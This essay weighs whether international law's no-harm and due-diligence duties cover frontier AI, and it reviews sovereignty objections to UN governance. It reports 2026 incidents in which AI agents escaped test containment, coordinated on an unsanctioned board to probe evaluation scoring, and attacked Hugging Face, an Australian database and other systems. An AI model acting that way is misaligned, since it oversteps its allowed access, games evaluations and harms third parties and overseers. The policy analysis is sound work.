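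In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn anyone. It held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the danger, which control of the territory does not by itself prove, and it must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

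Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1972, gives states the sovereign right to exploit their resources under their own environmental policies, but also the responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The declaration was non-binding, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice recognised the duty as part of international law.

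The International Law Commission (2001) then drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, including harm to people, property and the environment. A government must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other states or minimise the risk of it, and must require hazardous activities to get its authorisation first. The articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them in 2015, and governments have not concluded one since. The articles bind states only where they restate customary law. The basic duty of prevention does restate it, but some of the detailed procedures may not.

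In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them without properly informing it. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could cause serious harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform Argentina, but it let the one completed mill keep running because Argentina had not proved harmful pollution.

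The most recent step is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, given on 23 July 2025. It was only the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion, according to the American Society of International Law. The court applied the duty to a global danger to which every country contributes, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail. It also held that the duty can arise before any harm has occurred, if there is a risk of significant harm.

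An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is the best available evidence of what the court thinks the law is. Governments accept the rule more readily than they accept its application to themselves. In May 2026 the UN adopted a resolution affirming the opinion, and Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, complained that countries afraid of being blamed had inserted clauses to limit it.

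### What reasonable care involves

The rule requires "due diligence", which means a government must do what can reasonably be expected to prevent the harm. A state that regulated a dangerous industry well has complied even if an accident happens, but a state that ignored the industry may be in breach. The table lists the main duties in the commission's articles and the 2025 opinion, with a guess at what each would mean if the rule covers frontier AI.

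| Duty | What a government must do | Possible meaning for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Look for evidence of danger, and study risky projects before they start | Test whether models can attack computer networks or escape their test environments |
| Regulate private actors | Pass laws, enforce them and monitor compliance | Supervise developers, with power to halt unsafe work |
| Notify and consult | Tell states at risk when this is needed to choose precautions | Warn of unusually dangerous work and share what incidents have revealed |
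| Keep up | Raise the standard as knowledge and technology improve | Change the rules after a serious incident |

The standard is stricter when the danger is greater. The International Court of Justice also expects more of a state with money, experts and working institutions, so if the rule applies to frontier AI, the United States and China would be held to the highest standard. The court also expects states to use readily available safety technology.

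A government cannot meet the standard just by obeying its own law. During the American Civil War, the *Alabama* and other ships built in Britain raided Union shipping, and Britain later defended itself by citing the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators rejected this defence in 1872, and the International Law Commission quotes their complaint that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

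Non-binding texts can also affect what counts as reasonable care. In the climate opinion, the court wrote that the current standards relevant to due diligence may come from both binding and non-binding norms. A General Assembly declaration urging states to have frontier models tested before release would not create a duty to test. But if the no-harm rule already applied, judges might consult the declaration when deciding whether a government that required no tests had taken enough care. An objecting state has more reason to worry about this effect of mild declarations than about their turning into customary law on their own. It is unclear how far judges would hold a state to a standard it had voted against.

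Some of the procedures would fit AI badly. Under the commission's articles, a government that finds a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their response before it authorises the activity. A large training run can finish in a month or two, and the government might have to notify every state. Reporting incidents is more practical. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for critical incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a harmful autonomous cyberattack.

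### Does the rule cover AI?

The rule against transboundary harm applies to some of the effects of AI data centres on air and water. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm*, a 2025 preprint covering 247 projects, uses it to address effects that cross borders. But this offers little help to a government worried that a model might disable its power grid, because it concerns environmental damage from the infrastructure behind the model rather than damage the model itself causes.

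The recent judgments mostly concern the environment, and the 2025 opinion uses environmental language throughout. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's new study of due diligence, has asked in a lecture whether the court has opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the commission, suggests in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the duty of prevention as its environmental form, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. But he warns that environmental procedures may become distorted if lawyers transfer them to other fields.

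The broad reading is more convincing. Corfu Channel concerned ships and sailors, not the environment, and nobody has explained why a state's duty of care to its neighbours should cover sulphur pollution but not a known danger to their hospitals' computers. Still, Oyarzábal's warning suggests that any duty concerning AI would be vaguer than the environmental one. A state might have to take care but not produce a formal impact assessment.

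#### Harm through software

The commission's articles apply only to activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences". Under the commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality rather than from someone's later decision. In the commission's example of stockpiled weapons, the articles cover the risk that the depot will blow up but not the risk that a government will fire the weapons.

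Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and shuts down a Portuguese hospital's computers, and patients die. This resembles the exploding depot, because nobody decided to attack the hospital. If a criminal instead designs malware with a model published by a Chinese company, a human decision intervenes, as it does when a government fires its missiles. The articles would probably not cover that case. The older duty from Corfu Channel might, if the criminal worked from Chinese territory and the Chinese authorities knew. If he had downloaded the model in Brazil, China's connection to the crime would be much weaker.

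The purpose of the commission's limit is a better guide to whether the articles cover the escaped agent than the physical nature of software is. A program running on chips is a physical process, but so is an electronic bank transfer, and the commission plainly meant to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. It adopted the limit to keep the subject manageable, and an agent that stops the pumps at a waterworks has more in common with a failing dam than with a change in interest rates. In any case, the limit defines only the scope of the articles, and customary law may extend further.

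#### A private developer

Governments have a weak defence if they argue that companies develop frontier AI, because the no-harm rule makes a state answerable for its own failure to supervise. A company owned the smelter at Trail. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately, according to the International Law Commission. Nobody had to show in either case that the government controlled the company.

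According to the commission's commentary, a state's duty over private operators is limited to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it. The government does not have to run the data centre or guarantee that the company obeys the rules.

#### Dangers that may never happen

Many of the worst harms attributed to frontier AI, such as engineered pandemics or a permanent loss of human control, have not happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. The commission's definition of risk can still cover them, because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society, used a very similar definition for the environment outside national borders. Risk in this sense depends on the combined effect of probability and severity. For example, a one in ten thousand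 chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths. The commission did not tell governments to do this calculation, and nobody can estimate the probability for AI with much confidence.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of law that covers any existential risk, and combine it with the duty to protect the right to life. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

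The climate opinion, which came four months later, supports part of this. The court held that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But it treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state owes under the duty to prevent environmental harm, which is narrower than a general principle covering every existential risk. The human rights argument has a further difficulty, since states disagree about how far they owe human rights duties to people outside their territory, and most people at risk from an American model live outside the United States.

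Disagreement among experts probably lowers the standard of care without removing the duty. The court called the standard for climate change stringent partly because scientists have established the danger beyond dispute. AI has no comparable body of evidence. Reports by the UN's new scientific panel could begin to provide one, whether or not the US government approves of the panel. Governments also have to look for evidence themselves, so a government that had commissioned no studies could not use the lack of evidence to excuse its inaction.

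#### States that reject the duty online

The most serious difficulty is that governments have discussed whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace and have not agreed. In 2015 a UN group of government experts adopted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks. According to UNIDIR, a second group specified in 2021 that a state has the necessary knowledge when it is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. That group did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks.

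The Netherlands and Japan regard due diligence online as a legal obligation. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the practice and legal acceptance needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation, and Britain doubted that a specific rule for cyberspace existed. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views. According to Digital Watch, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed by how little the draft final report of more recent UN cybersecurity talks included on due diligence.

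Doubts from the countries where developers build the leading models carry considerable weight, since a customary rule needs general acceptance. But they carry less if the basic rule predates cyberspace and applies beyond it. A state that accepted the rule in *Corfu Channel* would have to explain why a new way of doing harm needs a new rule, and the usual approach is to apply existing law to new technology until states agree on an exception. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and is likely to need several years. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory, and that qualifier is probably right until the Commission finishes its work.

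### The incidents of 2026

The danger became real, at least on a small scale, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

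Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

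All these developers are American, so the United States is the obvious state to hold to a duty of care. But the no-harm rule applies only if the victim is in another state or under another state's jurisdiction, and this is uncertain for most of the incidents.

| Incident | Victim | In another state? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face | Unclear. It is a New York company with French founders and an office in Paris |
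| OpenAI agent, disclosed 23 September | Australian government health statistics database | Yes |
| Anthropic, four cases | Outside systems, including a public software repository | Not publicly established. Anyone in the world could download from a public repository |
| Meta, one case | Another company | Not publicly established |
| Google, three cases | Three companies | Not publicly established |

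Australia therefore has the clearest complaint, but it would still have to show significant harm. The International Law Commission sets this threshold above "detectable" but below "serious" or "substantial", and looks for a real, measurable effect on things such as health, industry or property. An agent that only read some statistics may not have had such an effect. Australia's case would be stronger if the agent altered records, exposed patients' information or forced the government to rebuild the system.

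Australia would also have to show that the American government could have foreseen the danger. Just Security identifies this as a gap in the law, because state responsibility usually depends on foreseeable harm and agents can be unpredictable. But the commission asks what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Before July, the government could perhaps have said that nobody expected hundreds of agents to break out of a test together. That defence became much weaker after OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and other developers found similar cases, and it would be weaker still for an incident in 2027.

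The question would then be what the government had done about it. The federal government could point to the voluntary testing scheme of June and the White House accord of September, since the law lets each country choose its own means. But neither has an enforcement mechanism, and under the climate opinion, due diligence includes laws, administrative procedures and enforcement. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit could help the United States show that its courts can deal with such failures, but a foreign government could also use it to show that Washington should have foreseen them.

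Even a state with a good claim might get no remedy. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s and China has never given one, so neither would normally have to answer a claim there. A victim state could take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations towards the state at fault, but Australia is unlikely to do that to its main ally over a database. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) criticizes research on responsible AI for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting who should pay for it afterwards, especially when it crosses borders.

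### Why a duty of care does not admit inspectors

The Corfu Channel judges treated the duty of care as separate from any right of entry. They found that Albania had failed in its duty. Britain had lost 44 men and the evidence was in the water, but the judges still held that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping for mines without Albania's consent.

The later law also keeps the two questions apart. Under the commission's articles, states likely to be affected may take part in managing a risk, but according to the commentary, they cannot veto the activity. The commission used "monitoring" in the articles to mean a government's inspections of its own hazardous industries. In Pulp Mills, the court left each state to decide what an impact assessment should contain. The articles also allow a government to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets,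 although it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. American and Chinese officials would surely use that exception to withhold model weights and training methods.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) come closest to inspection in their provision on disputes. If the states concerned cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either side can require an impartial fact-finding commission. This would be useful after an AI incident, but the provision includes no right to enter a site, and the parties need only consider the findings in good faith. Without a treaty, no state has to accept the procedure.

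In the Trail case, the no-harm rule explains why Canada was answerable, but outsiders could study the smelter because Canada had consented to arbitration in a 1935 treaty. Technical experts working for the tribunal supervised trial operation of the smelter for several seasons before the final decision, and the tribunal ordered continuing measurements of its emissions.

A state that refuses access may weaken its position in a later case. The Corfu Channel judges noted that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents a victim from obtaining direct proof, so they let the victim rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. In the Australian case, investigators could examine the damaged system's logs at home without asking permission. They could also seek OpenAI's records through Australia's treaty with the United States on criminal investigations. If the United States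 declined to help, a court with jurisdiction could take that into account when weighing the rest of the evidence.

### What this does to each objection

The competence objection loses the most force. A government that wants to keep frontier AI off the General Assembly's agenda must argue that it is an essentially domestic matter, and its opponents can now point to a plausible legal duty towards other states. They do not have to prove that the duty exists, just as Britain did not have to prove in 1923 that its treaties were still in force. Whether the United States owed Australia more care is likewise a question of international law.

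The no-harm rule also resolves the British worry of 1952 that everything has effects abroad. It covers significant harm but not ordinary competition, so it does not make tariffs or most AI policy an international matter. A country's policies on chatbots in its schools, or on jobs lost to AI at home, remain domestic.

The case for a resolution aimed at a single country's training run would also be stronger, since its sponsors could cite a real intrusion into a foreign government's system. But the rule requires a state to take care and does not normally require it to give up an activity, so it supports a call for better containment of test agents more strongly than a call to stop training altogether.

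However dangerous frontier AI may be to its neighbours, a state that has not agreed to inspections may turn inspectors away unless the Security Council orders otherwise. A state that refuses inspections still has a duty to assess the risks, supervise its companies and warn other states where the rule requires this.

Cross-border risk only partly weakens the policy objection. Kratsios's view that each country should make the rules for its own people is reasonable for harm that stays within that country. It doesn't work when an American AI agent has entered an Australian government database, because Australians cannot vote in American elections and their parliament cannot supervise OpenAI's tests in the United States.

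Yet the no-harm rule relies on national regulation and leaves governments a wide choice of methods. An official who prefers national rules to a global regulator can therefore accept the duty and argue that her country already fulfils it. She would need evidence that the national rules protect foreigners as well as citizens. The audits under the White House accord could provide some, if the US government were able to show the results to the Australian government.

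## How strong are the objections apart from the law?

A government can lose the legal argument about domestic jurisdiction and still be right that it, rather than an international body, should make the rules for frontier AI. As arguments about who should decide, the objections to non-binding statements are fairly weak. The objections to inspection are stronger, though a well-designed agreement could meet several of them.

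### Who answers to the voters?

The most principled objection is that the UN General Assembly is not accountable to voters, whereas Americans can vote out a Congress whose AI laws they dislike. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, relied on this idea at the Security Council in September 2026. In New Delhi that February, he had supported it by saying that AI governance concerns "particular people, and so it must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

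This objection has considerable merit. Nauru, with 12,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with 1.4 billion. Many of the governments voting don't hold free elections, and a majority of governments could adopt a text that most of the world's people would reject.

But the argument assumes that the people who elect the legislators are the people who bear the risk. In the same speech, Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Those foreign users don't elect Congress, and Americans likewise have no vote on safety precautions in China. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticizes Kratsios for never explaining how guarding sovereignty closely would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help.

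This reply does not show that foreigners should be able to overrule Congress. American interest rates affect Canadians, and nobody proposes to give Canadians a vote on them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests something less than a veto, with the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of their frontier models and affected parties having rights to supervise. Even prompt warnings after an incident, published test results and a way to claim compensation would give people abroad something they now lack, and Congress would still write American law.

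The accountability objection would also be stronger if Congress had made more of the decisions about frontier AI. The main federal checks on frontier models in 2026 are the voluntary testing scheme and the White House accord, and Congress passed neither. Unelected company executives make most of the decisions about what to train and release.

### Does a treaty give sovereignty away?

Kratsios told the governments in New Delhi that they need not join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In 1923, the world court rejected the similar view that a state gives up sovereignty by entering a treaty.

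In March 1921 Germany refused to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions for the Polish naval base at Danzig. The peace between Poland and Russia was not yet in force, and Germany cited its neutrality rules. The ship lost thirteen days waiting and then sailing round Denmark. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The German government argued that a state's rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it could not have given them up in advance.

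Germany lost the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923) at the Permanent Court of International Justice. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but they declined to call that an abandonment of sovereignty. "The right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty," they wrote. They also said that if a clause limiting sovereignty is unclear, that is a reason to read it narrowly, though not so narrowly as to destroy what the state plainly granted. Judges today rely on this presumption less, so a government worried about inspectors' powers should get precise wording.

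An inspection treaty would also answer much of the accountability objection in the United States, because the Senate would have to approve it. A president can endorse a summit declaration without the Senate's approval. The texts that impose the fewest obligations on a country are therefore the least likely to have its legislature's approval.

The *Wimbledon* judgment treated Germany's signing of the Treaty of Versailles as an exercise of sovereignty, even though Germany signed under threat of invasion. By that reasoning, a small country also exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty because it must admit inspectors or go without advanced chips. The judgment is a good answer to the United States, which can easily refuse a treaty, but a less satisfying one to governments that cannot.

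### One rule, one mistake

If every country adopts the same wrong rule, no country is left to try an alternative. Kratsios came close to this argument in New Delhi when he warned that AI must not go the way of nuclear power, a source of abundance that the world left unrealised for decades. He added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use centralised control, set up in the name of safety, for tyranny.

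Nuclear power is an awkward example for Kratsios, because high costs and national politics held it back, not a global regulator. France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. So governments can make what he would call a mistake without any common rule. The contrast still supports his general point, since each country chose for itself and the others could watch the results.

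Variety of this kind is valuable as long as a failed experiment mainly hurts the country that ran it, as with AI in schools and probably most AI policy. But when a model spreads itself across foreign networks or helps someone make a pathogen, one country's mistake harms other countries too. The entrenchment argument is therefore a good objection to a broad global code but a poor one to a narrow agreement on a few catastrophic dangers.

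A country that avoids UN rules may also end up with rules made by others. The European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are spreading without the involvement of most developing countries, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Critics it cites worry that European rules will fit badly with other countries' economies, customs and capacity to enforce them.

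A built-in date for review would help. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Choosing those conditions is harder. He considers leaving the decision to a council of experts, but expects governments to see this as a limit on their sovereignty. The council might worry most about AI systems beyond human control while a member government worries most about unemployment, or the council might be more cautious than any of the members. He suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems the governments had listed in advance, so that the governments would still decide what matters.

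### Spying and slowing the leader

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" to stifle AI. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). CSIS notes that his administration, in its AI Action Plan, accuses many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and falling increasingly under Chinese influence.

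The worry has some substance. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose both governments cap the computing power for a training run at the level American companies have just reached. The American companies would have to stop increasing it at once, while the Chinese ones could continue until they reached the same cap. American companies might keep an edge through better data and algorithms, which the cap would not restrict, but they would lose the advantage of bigger runs, and a rival could well sign for that reason.

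This drawback applies only to limits, though, not to discussion or monitoring. A treaty that only made both governments report large training runs would slow nobody down. Whether a cap is worth the slowdown depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the race is. Finke assumes that the governments signing his treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. In 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Two officials who disagree that much about the danger will disagree about the treaty even if they agree about sovereignty.

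The fear of spying is older than AI. Khrushchev objected to aerial inspection on these grounds, as Iraq did to UN inspectors, both with some reason. China's internet regulator had a related worry about Nvidia's chips. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different version of the concern, questioning whether anyone could police international limits on AI without a surveillance system covering all uses of the technology.

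That doubt is reasonable for rules about how people use AI, since users are everywhere. It applies much less to the largest training runs, which occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Countries could monitor each other's runs, and they could limit the monitoring to chips and computing time, which inspectors can count without seeing a model's weights.

Even with equal access, the country with the better models would have more to lose from a leak. In return, it would learn how close its rival is, which it can now only estimate from outside. The tools for protecting secrets during the more intrusive checks are unfinished, so the risk of spying remains the best reason to refuse those checks today. That risk is not a reason to oppose a declaration, because adopting one doesn't involve gathering information.

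### From advice to control

Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. He also said American safety measures made it unnecessary to constrain AI "with new global governance structures", according to Anews' *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026).

He could point to how quickly the UN's proposals have grown. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which has power over anyone. The dialogue first met in July 2026. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that by November Guterres wanted a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent checks on advanced models and reporting of serious incidents across borders. The Stockholm Declaration's duty not to damage other states' environment took a similar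 path more slowly, starting in a non-binding text and later becoming law.

Drift therefore happens, but Guterres's call binds nobody. The closing declaration in Bridgetown was a political appeal without firm promises of money. Beforehand, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, had told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the aim was to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". The United States, like any other government, can vote against the next step, decline to sign it, or put on record that it accepts no legal duty.

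Much of what Kratsios calls drift would be persuasion. More governments would become convinced, companies would adopt the same tests, and staying out would become embarrassing, but embarrassment is not a loss of sovereignty. The fear of drift is more reasonable for a country with a handful of diplomats, which cannot study every draft and object each time, than for the United States, which has enough lawyers to do so.

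### Countries without a frontier developer

Governments that want international rules also have a sovereignty argument. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres said AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said that power used to move between countries but is now moving to companies, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War are not equipped for this. He added that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, dpa-AFX reports.

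In July, Guterres told the first Global Dialogue that somebody was running an experiment on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A state with frontier developers can refuse its consent to inspectors, but other states can also appeal to consent, because nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

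Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more concrete in a conversation with Guterres. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off-switch for the AI it buys, which should be a condition of purchase.

Nobody in Barbados would have agreed to the bank hack, so the objection to it is close to the oldest complaint in the law of sovereignty, that an outsider entered without permission. Australia has already had such an intruder in a government database. The off-switch is a different problem because it concerns something Barbados chose to buy, and Barbados could bargain for better terms or do without it.

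States may find it hard to do without foreign AI suppliers. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) describes how a state can keep full legal authority over a public service and still be unable to change its AI supplier without disrupting that service. It might have to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. A supplier's government can also intervene. Tao and Sun report that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence after the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models worldwide.

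Most governments have also had little part in writing the rules. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI before. Africa produces less than 0.5 per cent of the world's machine-learning and language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026).

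At a meeting of Caribbean and American parliamentarians in September, Alicia Todd, head of the parliamentary network ParlAmericas, said everyone was getting access to AI and the real divide was over influence. Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, argued that one joint position would carry more weight than 15 Caribbean states speaking separately. He noted that many speech systems still do not recognise Caribbean English and Creole properly (Jamaica Information Service, *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI*, 2026).

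The objection that concentrated AI power erodes sovereignty is partly a complaint about weakness more than about sovereignty. Concentrated AI power does erode sovereignty when it harms a country that did not consent to the risk, or when a government no longer trusts a supplier but depends on it too much to leave. The lack of a national AI industry is a much weaker case, since countries have long imported aircraft and medicines they could not make, and Barbados can still ban any model it chooses.

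The argument does not by itself justify a role for the UN either. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that Mottley also wants countries to develop AI locally to safeguard their sovereignty. A country could secure an off-switch through a sales contract alone, though one with fewer than 300,000 people would probably have to negotiate it jointly with its neighbours.

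### Rival meanings of "AI sovereignty"

The American government also uses the word "sovereignty" to sell technology. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". He said no country could build everything itself, so other countries should adopt the best parts available while their own companies caught up. American firms would build infrastructure that the buyer would own. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, contrasted "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, with "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to control every layer of the supply chain (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

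The offer has some value, because a government that owns its data centre and runs an openly released model there is harder to cut off than one that rents access from a company in California. But it would still need foreign chips and, later, replacements for them. CSIS notes that the US government's order on AI exports also aims to spread American standards and governance models along with the equipment, to secure American dominance. This meaning of sovereignty suits a country that leads in AI and wants both customers and freedom from international rules.

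*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes "sovereignty-as-a-service", in which firms offer "sovereign" clouds and language models. It warns that this can crowd out meanings of sovereignty that are harder to sell. Those meanings presumably include the ability to vote on whether a ministry should use AI at all.

China's position paper of July 2026 opposes "digital intelligence hegemony" pursued in the name of national priority. In 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, complained to the Security Council about "high fences around a small yard", apparently meaning American export controls. Sovereignty here means freedom from American pressure, which suits a government that wants fewer restrictions on its imports and more users for its models. A country that replaced American systems with Chinese ones would still depend on a foreign supplier, although nobody could easily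 withdraw a model once the country had downloaded its weights.

*Who Can Change Course?* reviews research which found that European talk of AI sovereignty has generally been more about legal independence and competitiveness than about citizens' control. This emphasis helps European firms. Guterres also has an institutional interest, because the UN would gain a larger role under his framework. None of these interests makes a claim false. A better test is whether each government accepts for itself what it asks of others.

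### What governments ask of others

The United States rejects international rules for its own developers. Yet Trump has offered to lead an international verification system for biological weapons, and Congress is considering a law that would require chipmakers to track chips abroad. Helberg opposes global frameworks for AI but sees benefits in working with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

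This is partly consistent, since a government can prefer chosen partners over an organisation that includes its rivals. The chip law is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's principle. The US Congress would decide whether somebody tracks the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but Malaysians do not elect it. They could refuse to buy American chips, but they have few equally good alternatives. The United States would pass the test if it let another government check the location of chips in Texas on the same terms.

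China calls for a global standard for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models, and for every country to be free to choose its own technology. It also fought to prevent a UN debate on Xinjiang, and its law bars companies from handing data to foreign authorities without approval. China's support for a global standard would be much more convincing if it let foreign testers examine Chinese models before release.

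States without frontier developers can accept monitoring more easily, because inspections in California and Hangzhou would place no burden on them. But they also protect their authority where they have some. According to CSIS, when the Assembly created the scientific panel, many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted governments to shape the panel, while many Western states preferred independent experts.

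A government's inconsistency is a reason to distrust its motives, but does not refute its argument. Elected legislatures have a good claim to make national AI law whether or not the United States tracks chips.

### Statements, inspections and design

The table sorts the objections by what each one tells against. "Limits" means rules that restrict training or use, with or without inspectors.

| Objection | Against a declaration | Against inspection | Against limits | What good design could do |
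|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bodies do not answer to voters | Weak, since legislatures still decide | Moderate | Strong | Require each legislature's approval and report findings to it |
| One rule may entrench one mistake | Weak, unless the text prescribes methods | Weak | Strong for broad rules | Cover few dangers and set a date for review |
| Rivals may spy | None | Strong | None, apart from the checks needed | Give equal access and ask narrow questions |
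| Rivals may slow the leader | None | Weak | Strong | Little, except to phase limits in |
| Advice may become control | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Require fresh consent for every new power |

The design of a monitoring system can help most with the objection about spying, which is a practical problem about what inspectors can see. It can help least with the objection of a leading country that would lose its advantage under a cap. Phasing in the cap would only postpone that loss, and the government would have to believe that AI was dangerous enough to justify accepting it. Better inspection rules cannot persuade a government of that, though evidence from the UN's scientific panel or from further incidents might.
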